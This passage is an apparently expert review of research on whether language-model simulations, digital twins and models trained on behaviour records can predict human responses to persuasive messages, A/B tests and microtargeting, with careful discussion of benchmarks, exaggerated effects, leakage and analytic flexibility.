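A rerun has its own noise, so a forecaster could score higher than 69%. If two independent runs agree 69% of the time, a forecaster who knew the true direction of every effect would match the recorded results at most about 81% of the time. The simulations scored 70%, between the 57% for a trivial rule and the 81% limit, but with only 67 tests the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The simulations also tended to predict positive effects, and most of the real results were positive, which would raise the score even if the model couldn't tell a good banner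 from a bad one. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence of skill.

They also compared the decisions a company would make from the simulations with those it would make from the real tests. They labelled a new version "launch" if it had more than a 66% chance of being better, "harmful" if it had less than a 33% chance, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The decisions matched 41% of the time (standard error 6 points), compared with 33% by chance. The mismatches arose partly because the simulations exaggerated effects, which pushed the estimated chances too far towards 0% or 100%.

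### Two parts of the error

Hut and Masoero divide a simulation's error into two parts. Approximation error is how far the result would be from the truth if the model simulated every customer in the test. Subsampling error is the additional error from simulating only some of them.

Suppose a new banner really raises the click rate by 0.1 percentage points. Simulating every customer would give an increase of 0.9 points, but simulating 1,000 of them happens to give 1.3. The total error is 1.2 points, of which 0.8 is approximation error and 0.4 is subsampling error. Simulating more customers can remove only the subsampling error. To reduce the approximation error, the researcher needs a better model, better information about the customers or a correction based on real behaviour.

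Hut and Masoero tried such a correction. They simulated how customers would respond to the current version in a period before the test, and compared the simulated responses with what those customers had done. The simulated customers were too active, so the researchers fitted a formula that converts simulated responses into realistic ones, then applied it to the simulated test. This required records of earlier behaviour but not the result of the test. In 16 tests, the correction reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77.

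The reduction was so large because the original forecasts were far too big and the true effects were close to zero. Shrinking every forecast towards zero would have helped even if the forecasts contained no information about which banner was better. Like the rescaling of GPT-4's forecasts, shrinking does not change the predicted direction, so a marketer would choose the same banner.

Corrections also rest on assumptions, which Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) set out in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. The simulated answers have to capture everything about the new version that changes people's behaviour. If a banner works because of its colour and the model reads only the text, no correction can recover the effect. The relationship between simulated and real answers has to be the same in the new test as in the data used for the correction. Past tests can provide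 some evidence on both assumptions, but a company can't confirm either for a truly new message without testing it on people.

In their own application, to news headlines, the uncorrected simulation recovered only 39% of the human effect. A correction fitted to human data closed the gap. Hut and Masoero's simulations overestimated effects instead, so a company can't know in advance whether to adjust a simulated effect up or down.

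A company can also use an uncertain prediction to make a real test more efficient, as Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026) propose in *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*. An ordinary test divides its allowance for false alarms equally between finding that the new version is better and finding that it is worse. If a model predicts that the new version is better, the company can give that direction three-quarters of the allowance, so that it needs less evidence to detect a real improvement. If the prediction is right, the chance of detecting the effect is at least 75% of what it would be in a test for an improvement alone. If the prediction is wrong, the chance is at least half that of an ordinary test. The overall rate of false alarms stays the same. A persuader using this method would need fewer real trials to reach the same confidence.

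### Higher scores in selected tests

Other simulations of A/B tests have scored higher, but on tests chosen for their clearer results. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, built 935 profiles from anonymised shopping records and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge different designs from each profile's point of view. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 75% of 20 tests that measured clicks and 80% of 20 that measured subscriptions. The researchers started with more than 50 click tests and 40 subscription tests, and excluded those where the real result was ambiguous.

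The result depended heavily on the question format. In the best format, the model saw both designs together and rated each from 1 to 10. When it saw one design at a time, as a real customer would, its accuracy fell to between 40% and 45%, no better than tossing a coin. Across three Claude models and four question formats, accuracy on all 40 tests ranged from 40% to 78%. The best score from twelve combinations on so few tests will partly reflect luck, so that combination would probably score below 78% on new tests.

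Showing simulated customers the whole website may improve predictions. In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) sent 600 simulated shoppers to browse two versions of each of 50 online shops on a major e-commerce platform. The simulated shoppers correctly predicted whether a redesign would make people more or less likely to put something in their basket in 77% of the shops (95% confidence interval 66% to 87%). The correlation between the predicted and real size of the change was 0.55. Accuracy was 70% when the simulated shoppers could read the page but not see it, and 44% when they did not have profiles based on the shop's real visitors.

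Li and colleagues chose shops where the two versions looked substantially different, and excluded cases where promotions or price changes could have affected sales. An earlier version of the work, also called *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026), had only 20 shops and compared sales before and after each redesign instead of randomly assigning visitors to a version. Li and colleagues warn that the same method could help a shop adopt manipulative designs that raise sales at its customers' expense.

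### Learning from what people clicked

Training on records of behaviour can greatly improve a model's predictions. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An used tests from Upworthy, a news site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. When they asked Claude Opus 5.5 which of two headlines had attracted more clicks, it was right for 72.1% of 2,892 pairs. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, was right for 53.7% when they asked which headline it would click on as a reader. After they trained it on the clicks from earlier tests, its accuracy rose to 86.5%.

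Training taught the small model patterns that even the larger model had only partly learned. For example, headlines with question marks tended to get fewer clicks, but the small model tended to pick them before training. Opus 5.5 predicted a disadvantage, but one less than half its actual size. Putting examples in the prompt worked less well than training. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right for only 71.2% of the pairs when its prompt included the ten most similar pairs with their answers.

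*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports that survey respondents did no better than chance at this task with headlines from the same archive. Their results can't be fairly compared with the models' scores, because Jung and An used only pairs with clearly different click rates, and a third of the later tests contained no such pair. In the full set of tests, which had about four headlines each, the trained model picked the most popular headline 46% of the time.

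Training helped more with some kinds of behaviour than others. In predicting likes on 200 new short videos, a trained model that was also given text describing the video's frames was right 78% of the time, compared with 58% for Sonnet with the same information. When Sonnet was given the reader's earlier clicks, it predicted clicks on news articles as well as the trained model did. Neither model was much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

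Organisations with large records of their audience's behaviour, such as platforms and advertisers, may therefore be able to predict responses much better than someone who only has access to a leading model. But a click shows only that a headline caught someone's attention, not that the article changed their beliefs.

### Why the results differ

Vivalt's direct forecasts clearly beat simple benchmarks, while Hut and Masoero's simulations may not have. This could be because direct forecasts work better, but the two studies also differ in their models, interventions, effect sizes and scoring methods.

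In the headline tests, Jung and An asked three models which headline had received more clicks and, separately, which one they would click on as a reader. All three were less accurate when answering as a reader. Jung and An also cite a study by Maiorano in which a panel of ten simulated readers ranked headlines less accurately than a single prompt about a generic reader. Both findings favour the simpler method, but only for headlines from one website. Benomar, Perelli and colleagues found the opposite in the shopping tests, where they predicted 75% of the click tests correctly with 935 profiles and 45% with a single prompt that had no profile.

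Newer models probably account for some of the difference. Vivalt's comparison includes some of the strongest public models, and GPT-5.1 was noticeably worse than its successors. But more capable models don't always predict more accurately. With the rating method that worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 was right in 60% of the 40 shopping tests, compared with Sonnet's 78%.

Larger effects are easier to predict. Benomar and colleagues showed this with public ratings of books, jokes and films, where the simulations were more accurate when two items' average ratings were further apart. Many of Vivalt's questions compare a substantial programme with no programme, while Hut and Masoero's compare one banner with another. A model that forecasts the effects of programmes well might still be little help in comparing banners.

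To separate these explanations, researchers would need to use one current model to make both direct and simulated forecasts of the same tests. The tests would have to include large and small effects, all measured precisely enough to tell a wrong forecast from a noisy result.

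## Predicting particular people and groups

A newspaper may know which headline will attract the most clicks overall without knowing which readers each headline will attract. Targeted influence requires that knowledge, because sending different messages to different people helps only if they respond differently and the sender can predict who will respond to which message.

In the invented example below, a message argues for a carbon tax. The table shows how strongly each person would support the tax, from 0 to 100, with and without reading the message.

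| | Without the message | With the message | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Democrat | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| Ben, Democrat | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Carla, Republican | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| Dan, Republican | 20 | 18 | −2 |

A forecaster could try to predict the average effect in each group, which is 1 point for Democrats and 3 for Republicans. It is harder to predict the 2-point difference between those effects, which statisticians call an interaction, and harder still to predict the change in one person, such as Carla's 8 points.

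Knowing people's opinions is not enough for either of the harder tasks. Suppose a forecaster assumed the message would change nothing and predicted that these four people would give their usual opinions. The predictions would have a correlation of 0.99 with the answers the four people gave after reading the message. But they wouldn't help a campaign choose whom to send it to.

### Differences between groups

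In their preprint on the 70 survey experiments, Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted treatment effects about equally well for different genders, ethnic groups and political parties. But its predictions of how effects differed between groups had correlations close to zero with the actual differences: −0.01 for gender, 0.16 for ethnicity and −0.03 for party. These correlations are not corrected for sampling noise.

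The two results are compatible because few effects in the archive varied much by group. If a message raises support by about 3 points among both men and women, a forecast of 3 points for everyone will be accurate for each group without predicting how they differ. GPT-4 had little real variation to predict, so its near-zero correlations don't show that it would miss a large difference. Given those correlations, though, its accuracy within groups is not evidence that it can target messages.

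Measuring these differences also takes a very large experiment. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 3,200 people in total. In a sample split evenly between men and women, detecting a difference of 0.05 SD between the effect on men and the effect on women takes 16 times as many, or about 51,000. The experiments in the published archive averaged about 1,700 participants, so noise must account for much of the measured variation between groups.

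According to Bickley, the published version in *Nature* qualifies the finding of similar accuracy by reporting some differences that favoured white and Republican samples.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. It compared real and simulated results for 1,052 American adults in five experiments, splitting the participants by ideology, party, gender, race, age and education. This gave 30 differences in treatment effects. Only two were statistically significant among the real participants, and chance alone would produce about 1.5.

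The simulations produced many more:

| Information given to the model | Significant differences (of 30) | Of these, not found in people | Typical size compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 12 | 12 | 5.5 times |
| Long interview | 10 | 8 | 2.3 times |
| Interview and survey answers | 12 | 11 | 2.1 times |

Some of the simulated differences could be real differences that the human sample was too small to detect. The two significant human differences had margins of error of about ±0.25 SD, which is larger than the entire effect of many persuasive messages. But the simulated differences correlated with the human ones at only 0.26 to 0.28 when the model was given an interview, and at −0.06 when it was given only demographics.

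The models may overestimate how much group membership matters. The average correlation between political attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 in simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 in simulations based on interviews and surveys. Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center also found that simulated answers to ordinary survey questions exaggerated the differences between groups. If a model predicts nearly all of someone's opinions from their party, it may predict which arguments they will accept in the same way.

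### Differences between individuals

Groups with the same average response can contain people who respond very differently. An average effect of 3 points could mean that everyone moved by 3 points, or that one person in ten moved by 30 and the rest didn't move at all. Targeting would be valuable only in the second case, and only if the persuader could identify the people who would move.

Researchers can't observe an individual's treatment effect directly, because the same person can't both read a message and not read it. They can ask people's opinions before and after the message, but answers also change for other reasons. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, people's answers to questions with ordered options, such as "agree" to "disagree", correlated at 0.76 with their first answers.

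Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have an SD of 25 points and are as unstable as that. Suppose also that people's true responses to a message have an SD of 5 points. The measured changes would then have an SD of about 18 points, and nearly all of that variation would be noise. Even a perfect forecast of each person's true response would correlate with the measured changes at only about 0.28. This much noise makes it hard to test a model's predictions for individuals, and just as hard to train a model to make them.

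A randomised experiment gives only indirect evidence of how much people's responses vary. If they do vary, and the variation is unrelated to people's original opinions, answers will be more spread out in the treated group than in the control group. In this example, the standard deviation would rise from 25 to about 25.5, and reliably detecting that increase would take around 20,000 people in each group.

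Because individual effects are so hard to measure, most research on simulating particular people tests whether a model can predict their answers.

### Building a digital twin

To make a digital twin, a researcher collects detailed information about a real person, puts it in a language model's prompt and asks the model to answer new questions as that person. Park and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk to each participant for about two hours. It asked for their life stories and their views on social issues, and followed up on their answers. Participants also completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in the five experiments.

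The researchers then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The prompt for each question left out that person's answer to it, and the researchers dropped any question that closely resembled one from the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
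| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A simulation based only on demographics was barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interviews and surveys together closed about two-thirds of the gap between that simulation's accuracy and the consistency of people's own answers.

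A shorter interview would have been nearly as useful. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The model could also use the interviews to infer which party people supported, about as consistently as they reported it themselves two weeks apart. Anyone with a long record of what a person has said might therefore learn much about that person's opinions without a questionnaire.

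The gains didn't extend to the economic games. In one of them, a participant decides how much money to send to a stranger, who receives three times that amount and can return some of it. Within each game, the correlation between people's choices and those of the twins based on their two-hour interviews averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between people's own choices two weeks apart.

The twins also exaggerated treatment effects. With both interviews and survey answers, the median simulated effect in the five experiments was 4.9 times the human one, down from 8.2 times with demographics alone. Over a third of the remaining exaggeration arose because the twins gave answers that were too similar, which reduced the SD used to scale the effects. The rest came from larger differences between the treatment and control groups, so scaling by the human SD wouldn't have removed that part.

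Five of the researchers have stakes in companies that simulate people, although they designed the study and collected the data before those companies existed.

### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins a harder test. An existing panel of Americans had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background, which took almost two and a half hours on average. The researchers invited them back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

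The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20. It was 0.145 when the model was given only demographics, and 0.08 when it was given no information about the person. The twins were therefore somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher answers, but their answers were hardly any closer to the actual ones. On a measure where 100% means no error, the twins scored 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for demographics alone, 73.4% for no personal information and 62.9% for random answers.

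The weak result doesn't seem to be specific to GPT-4.1. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, but the highest correlation they obtained was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 on a different setting.

Two of the conditions that lowered the correlations matter for persuasion. The twins did worse on political subjects and when different people saw different versions of a question, as happens in many experiments.

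Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins distorted human behaviour:

| Distortion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. |
| Stereotyping | The twins' answers were closer to those of simulations based on demographics than to those of the real people. |
| Representation bias | The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. |
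| Ideological bias | The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring. |
| Hyper-rationality | The twins knew more facts than people and were more likely to choose the answer that good reasoning would favour. |

Hyper-rationality matters especially for judging manipulation, because manipulation can exploit errors in reasoning. One such error is the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more appealing. The real participants showed this effect and the twins didn't. People also tend to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic version of the experiment, but not when the researchers tested it in a new way. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably learned the classic result from its training data. A forecast based on such twins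 could therefore underestimate the effect of a new manipulative technique while correctly predicting that of a famous one.

Park and colleagues later checked for the same distortions and found that richer information reduced most of them. Twins based on interviews and surveys matched the real person's answer 73% of the time and the answer of a simulation with no personal information 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues had found that twins were closer to the generic simulation than to the person. Inaccuracy for less educated people may be partly because their own answers changed more over two weeks, which would make them harder for any forecaster to predict.

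The two studies used different models and measures, but differences in their questions probably explain much of the gap. Park and colleagues asked about subjects close to the information the model already had. By their estimate, the interviews directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions were about unfamiliar articles, products and situations. A persuader testing a new message would also be asking about something unfamiliar, so the correlation of 0.20 is probably the better guide to what a twin would add. That correlation measures how well twins predict answers, and neither study shows that a twin can identify which individuals a message will persuade.

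### Training on human responses

Researchers can train a model on people's past responses instead of describing a person in the prompt. Kolluri and colleagues built SocSci210, a dataset from 210 experiments that includes each participant's demographics, what they saw and how they answered. A model trained on it can learn how different groups answer and how answers change with the message.

The researchers measured the distance between the distributions of predicted and human answers. For studies the model had never seen, training brought a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model, 26% closer to the human answers. The trained model was 13% closer than GPT-4o. Random answers score about 0.2 on this measure. A perfect forecaster would still score about 0.1 because the human data contain noise. A model that started at 0.2 could therefore improve by at most about 50%, so 26% is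 a substantial gain.

Training helped much more when the new question resembled the old ones. Training on some of a study's experimental conditions improved the model's predictions for the others by 71%. Training on as little as 10% of an experiment's data reduced the error for the remaining participants by 13%. A campaign that has already tested several messages on one subject may therefore gain more from training than one starting on a new subject. None of these figures measures whether the model could predict which group a message would affect most.

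Centaur is a better-known model trained on human behaviour. Binz and colleagues built it by training an open Llama model on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Kolluri and colleagues point out that this dataset doesn't include participants' demographics, so it offers little direct information about how groups differ. When Peng and colleagues used Centaur to run their digital twins, it did worse than GPT. They suggest that the older Llama model or the way they presented the questions may have been responsible. The result therefore doesn't rule out the approach, but it shows that training on millions of choices doesn't guarantee that a model will imitate particular people well in new situations.

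Park and colleagues separated the effect of training from that of personal information. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, another open model, on some participants' data and tested it on others. Given interviews and survey answers, it predicted 75.2% of the General Social Survey answers correctly, up from 69.0% before training. When they trained and tested it with demographics alone, it predicted 62.2% correctly. Detailed personal information therefore added 13.0 percentage points, about twice the 6.2 points added by training.

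The trained model also stopped exaggerating treatment effects: the median ratio of its predicted effects to the human effects was 1.0. But it had been trained on other participants' answers to the same five experiments, and in one of them it still predicted no effect when the human effect was 0.37 SD. Its predicted differences between groups correlated with the human differences at 0.43, better than any of the untrained simulations, but five of the six significant differences it predicted were absent in people. Training a model this way requires existing results for the same messages, so its advantage is much less useful for choosing new ones.

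### What targeting is worth

Experiments on political advertising suggest how much a campaign could gain from knowing who responds to which advertisements. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested advertisements on real people, then used machine learning to decide which one to show to whom. They estimated that, when all the advertisements aimed to change the same policy attitude, targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, including showing everyone the advertisement that had tested best.

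That is a large relative gain, but it appeared mainly on one of the two policy issues the researchers studied. Targeting by more than one personal characteristic had no detectable further benefit. The advantage was also more limited when they used targeting to choose which policy issue to raise with each person. If these results hold more widely, a campaign could get most of the benefit of targeting from one well-chosen fact about each person, and a detailed digital twin would add little.

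The gain also depended on having tested the advertisements on people. To replace those tests, a language model would have to predict which message works better on which group. Suppose a campaign has two messages and an audience of two equal groups. The first message moves group A by 4 points and group B by 2, and the second does the reverse, so sending either message to everyone produces an average gain of 3 points. Sending each group the message that works better on it raises the average to 4, and sending each group the other message lowers it to 2.

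GPT-4's best correlation for differences between groups was 0.16. A forecaster with that correlation would match the messages correctly about 55% of the time, and the campaign's average gain would be about 3.1 points, barely more than without targeting.

Targeting can also do worse than a single message when the predicted differences are false. If one message moves everyone by 3 points and another moves everyone by 2, a campaign that sends the weaker message to half its audience, wrongly believing it works better on them, will gain an average of 2.5 points instead of 3. Models that exaggerate differences between groups make this mistake more likely.

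Predicting people's opinions can help a campaign even if it doesn't know which argument would change a particular person's mind. The campaign can avoid spending money on people who already agree, or send supporters a reminder to vote instead of an argument.

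## Checking whether agreement with human results is informative

When a simulation matches human results, an assessor needs to know whether a forecaster with no skill would have matched them just as well. Most persuasive messages have small effects, so a forecast of no effect is often nearly right. A model can also score well because its training data included the published results, or because its developers tried many prompts and reported the best one.

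### Comparing with a forecast of no effect

Researchers often judge a simulation with an equivalence test. They choose a margin, which is the largest error that wouldn't matter for the intended use. The error *E* is the simulated effect minus the human effect, and its standard error (SE) measures how much it would vary by chance if they repeated the comparison. The simulation passes if |*E*| + 1.645 × SE is smaller than the margin, so that the whole 90% confidence interval for the error lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

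Shao and colleagues point out that the same test can be applied to the zero reference. Its error is as large as the human effect, *b*, and the only uncertainty comes from the human experiment, so it passes whenever |*b*| + 1.645 × SE < margin, where SE is the standard error of the human effect. Anyone can calculate this from the published human results before running a simulation.

Suppose an experiment has 500 people in each group, which gives an SE of about 0.063 SD, and the margin is 0.20 SD. If the message's measured effect is 0.08 SD, the zero reference scores 0.08 + 1.645 × 0.063 = 0.184 and passes. If the measured effect is 0.15 SD, the zero reference scores 0.254 and fails. The table compares the zero reference with a simulation that predicts 0.14 SD in both cases, with an SE of 0.02.

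| Human effect | Zero reference's score | Simulation's score | Result at a margin of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.184 | 0.169 | Both pass |
| 0.15 | 0.254 | 0.119 | Only the simulation passes |

Only the second pass is evidence that the simulation responded to the message, and even then the zero reference should fail by a clear margin. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, the human effect is 0.118 SD with a standard error of 0.05, so the zero reference only just fails. A simulation that ignored the message would pass 43% of the time, because a little random noise could move its forecast in the right direction.

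The human experiment also limits how strict the test can be. If 1.645 × SE exceeds the margin, no independent simulation can pass, however accurate. A margin of 0.20 SD requires more than about 136 people per group, and a margin of 0.10 SD requires about 540. For a text message with an effect of 0.04 SD, a margin as small as the effect would require about 3,400 people per group, and few human experiments are that large.

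Shao and colleagues applied the test to GPT-4's original predictions for the archive of 70 survey experiments, using a margin of 0.20 SD and the 156 comparisons with a stated hypothesis. GPT-4 passed 58 and the zero reference, which always predicts no effect, passed 72, so GPT-4 would look worse on a simple count of passes. The zero reference also passed 42 of the 58 comparisons that GPT-4 passed.

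GPT-4's other 16 passes are much better evidence because they came from the 84 comparisons that the zero reference failed. A simulation that ignored the messages but had as much random noise as GPT-4 would have passed only 1.58 of those on average, so GPT-4 was clearly responding to the messages. The 42 passes it shared with the zero reference, 72% of its total, count against it less than they seem to. Even a simulation that reproduced every human effect, with the same noise added, would have shared about half its passes with the zero reference.

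GPT-4 probably failed many comparisons because it exaggerated the effects. A forecast of twice the true effect misses by as much as the zero reference does, so no margin can separate the two. When Shao and colleagues rescaled the predictions, GPT-4 passed 76 comparisons, including 22 that the zero reference failed. They chose the 0.20 SD margin after the archive's results were public. That margin is generous for persuasion, since it is five times the effect of the text message above.

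Their test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows how a pass on one outcome can hide a failure on another. One of the two experiments they simulated had 4,003 American participants, and its treatment group read that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. This raised people's intentions to speak out by only 0.007 SD. Sonnet predicted 0.028 SD and passed at a margin of 0.10. The zero reference also passed, as did two open models that predicted a slight fall in intentions. Across both experiments, Sonnet passed three of the four tests on intentions, while the zero reference passed all four.

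The message did change what people believed about others' views, but Sonnet predicted less than a fifth of that change. Its simulated participants did respond to the message. Those who had underestimated public support by more revised their beliefs more, and this relationship was almost as steep as in real people. A campaign relying on the simulation would still have concluded that the message barely corrected the misperception. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this outcome after seeing the results, so it may not be typical of Sonnet's errors.

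A forecaster can also beat the zero reference without using the message, for example by relying on the fact that studies of beliefs usually find larger effects than studies of behaviour. To check for this, an assessor can remove the message from the prompt, leave in the topic, audience and outcome, and measure how much accuracy falls. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) used this approach on 7,207 registered clinical trials. A model trained on the trial registry had 21% less error than always predicting the average effect. A version without information about the treatment had 30% less error, so including that information made the forecasts worse. A large language model had 57% less error, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether it used the information about the treatment.

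### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

Someone selling a simulation may have no experimental results, only evidence that its simulated people answer surveys realistically. Li and Ji's simulations of the 62-country climate experiment, with 59,508 participants, show why that evidence isn't enough. The table compares their three language models with two simple regressions, statistical formulas that predict answers from people's characteristics. All errors are in points on a 100-point scale.

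| | Average error in individual answers | Average error in treatment effects |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 24.3 to 26.1 | 8.7 to 9.4 |
| Regressions | 23.0 to 23.7 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The comparison shows that predictions can be similarly realistic but have very different errors about effects. It doesn't show that a regression could forecast the effect of a new message. The regressions had a large advantage because Li and Ji trained them on answers from people in every condition, including those who had received each message.

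Realism was also a poor guide to which countries' effects the models would predict well. The rank correlation between error in the answers and error in the predicted effects was only 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurately predicted effects, and chance alone would produce one or two.

Noise in the human results probably lowers that correlation. With 62 countries and 12 conditions, each group contained about 80 people on average. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the measured effect of one message in one country typically differs from the true effect by about 3 points. Some of the error that Li and Ji attribute to the models therefore comes from the experiment. But noise doesn't explain why the prompt that produced the most realistic answers made the predicted effects so much less accurate,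 because Li and Ji compared every prompt with the same human results.

Li and Ji attribute this to the models tying behaviour too closely to attitudes. In the human data, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with action, measured by how many trees people earned through a task. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with a prompt to reason from values to actions. A simulation like this will tend to predict that messages that change beliefs also change behaviour.

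But this can't be the whole explanation, because the prompt with the correlation of 0.75 also gave the most accurate estimates of effects overall. When Li and Ji told the model to treat attitudes and behaviour as independent, its errors about action grew by 2 to 3 points for all three messages they tried. They conclude that the models also fail to capture how particular messages lead to action.

The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and are now old, so these figures are a poor guide to how well a current model would do. Effects need to be tested directly whichever model is used, because errors cancel out only if they are common to both groups. A few mistakes can badly distort a comparison if they are more common in one group than in the other. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90% accuracy, but the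 95% confidence intervals calculated from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Unrealistic answers can still be a reason to reject a simulation. Shao and colleagues also simulated an experiment in which an AI facilitator helped five-person groups share information. In the human experiment, the facilitator increased the number of facts that groups mentioned by 2.9, out of a possible 30. Sonnet's simulated groups mentioned 27.24 facts on average without a facilitator, so the largest possible increase was 2.76, too small to match the human effect however well the simulation modelled the facilitator.

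### Testing for recall

Researchers rarely check whether a model could be recalling published results. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies comparing language models with people found only one that compared a model's predictions with people's on new scenarios. That study was Hewitt and colleagues' test on the 70-experiment archive.

The simplest check is to ask the model for the published result. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* reports such a test covering 125 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed by an average of 8.0 percentage points when the researchers named the survey and encouraged the model to recall its figures, but by 5.1 points when it predicted them from information in the prompt. The model could have learned the figures, since its training ended after the survey came out, but memory seems unlikely to explain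 its better predictions.

A model can recognise a study without being able to recall its results. Sonnet 5.5 recognised the American climate experiment in all 20 of Shao and colleagues' attempts, but it didn't give the published figure for public support when asked. Its forecast for beliefs about others was also far too low, which would be surprising if it were copying the published effect. But this doesn't rule out leakage, because a model may have learned something from a result it can't recite.

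Comparing accuracy before and after the training cut-off has a similar weakness. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) concludes that a jump in accuracy at the cut-off is evidence of leakage, but that the lack of a jump doesn't rule it out, because the leaked material may be older. Text from before the cut-off can also reveal the answer to a later question, as decisive polls do for an election. Pilot results and conference talks can do the same for experiments, which is why Vivalt searched for early disclosures.

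Someone who cares only about a fixed set of messages can avoid this problem. A campaign with forty drafts could choose ten at random, test them on people and score the model's forecasts for those ten. Hullman and colleagues explain that random selection makes the score a fair estimate for the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of it. With only ten messages, the estimate would be rough, and it would not apply to drafts the campaign wrote later.

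### Freedom to choose the settings

A researcher running a simulation has to choose a model, the wording of the prompt, how much information to include about each person, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much these choices affect the simulated correlation between belief that people get what they deserve and gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Among 85 real people, the correlation was 0.26. Across 252 combinations of these choices, the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

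All of these choices were defensible, and small changes could reverse the result. One combination using GPT-3.5 gave a correlation of 0.24, so close to the human figure that a researcher who stopped there would have reported an excellent simulation. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

Cummins also reanalysed part of the early work by Argyle and colleagues, which had tested whether simulated people reproduced the relationships among voters' characteristics and views. In the original simulation, the pattern of these relationships had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Across the usable results from 66 new combinations, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

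Choosing the best settings on one set of people and testing them on another shows how much of the success was luck. When Cummins did this with the 85 people, the chosen combination missed the human correlation by 0.003 in the first half of the sample but by 0.381 in the second. In the larger voter dataset, with 500 people, the score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. Part of the difference probably comes from noise in the smaller sample, so an assessor should check that the sets used for choosing and testing are both large enough.

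Cummins studied survey answers, but choices like these also affect predicted treatment effects, as in the shopping tests described earlier, and the best choice can depend on the kind of study. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 models on 12 psychology and economics studies, using four ways of describing the simulated people. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a detailed backstory for each person, instead of no description, raised its expected agreement with human findings on individual reasoning from 50% to 67%, but lowered it on strategic games from 51% to 20%.

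Trying many settings raises the best score even when none of them has any skill. Suppose a company tries twelve settings on 40 A/B tests, and each setting predicts no better than a coin toss. If their errors are independent, the best of the twelve will typically get about 63% right. An assessor who sees only that score can't tell whether it reflects modest skill or luck, so it helps to know how many settings the company tried and how the others performed. Cummins recommends that researchers fix their success criterion in advance and report the results for all plausible settings.

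### Counting false positives

A simulator that predicts an effect for almost every message will find nearly all the messages that work. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), which covers the 156 psychology and management experiments mentioned earlier, reports significant simulated effects in 68% to 83% of cases where the human study found none.

Suppose 8 of a campaign's 40 drafts would work, and a simulator flags three-quarters of the drafts that work and three-quarters of those that don't. It will flag 6 drafts that work and 24 that don't, so only 20% of the flagged drafts will work, the same proportion as in the original 40. Hullman and colleagues warn that this problem is especially serious when researchers search through many ideas and few are good.

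Cui and colleagues suggest that some of these results might reflect less noisy data. A human study can easily miss a small effect, so some of the apparent false positives may be real effects. That is a reasonable explanation for individual cases, but the simulated effects were also about two to three times as large as the human ones. An assessor can test the explanation by repeating some of the disputed experiments with many more people, or by including messages that should have no effect, such as a text on an unrelated subject.

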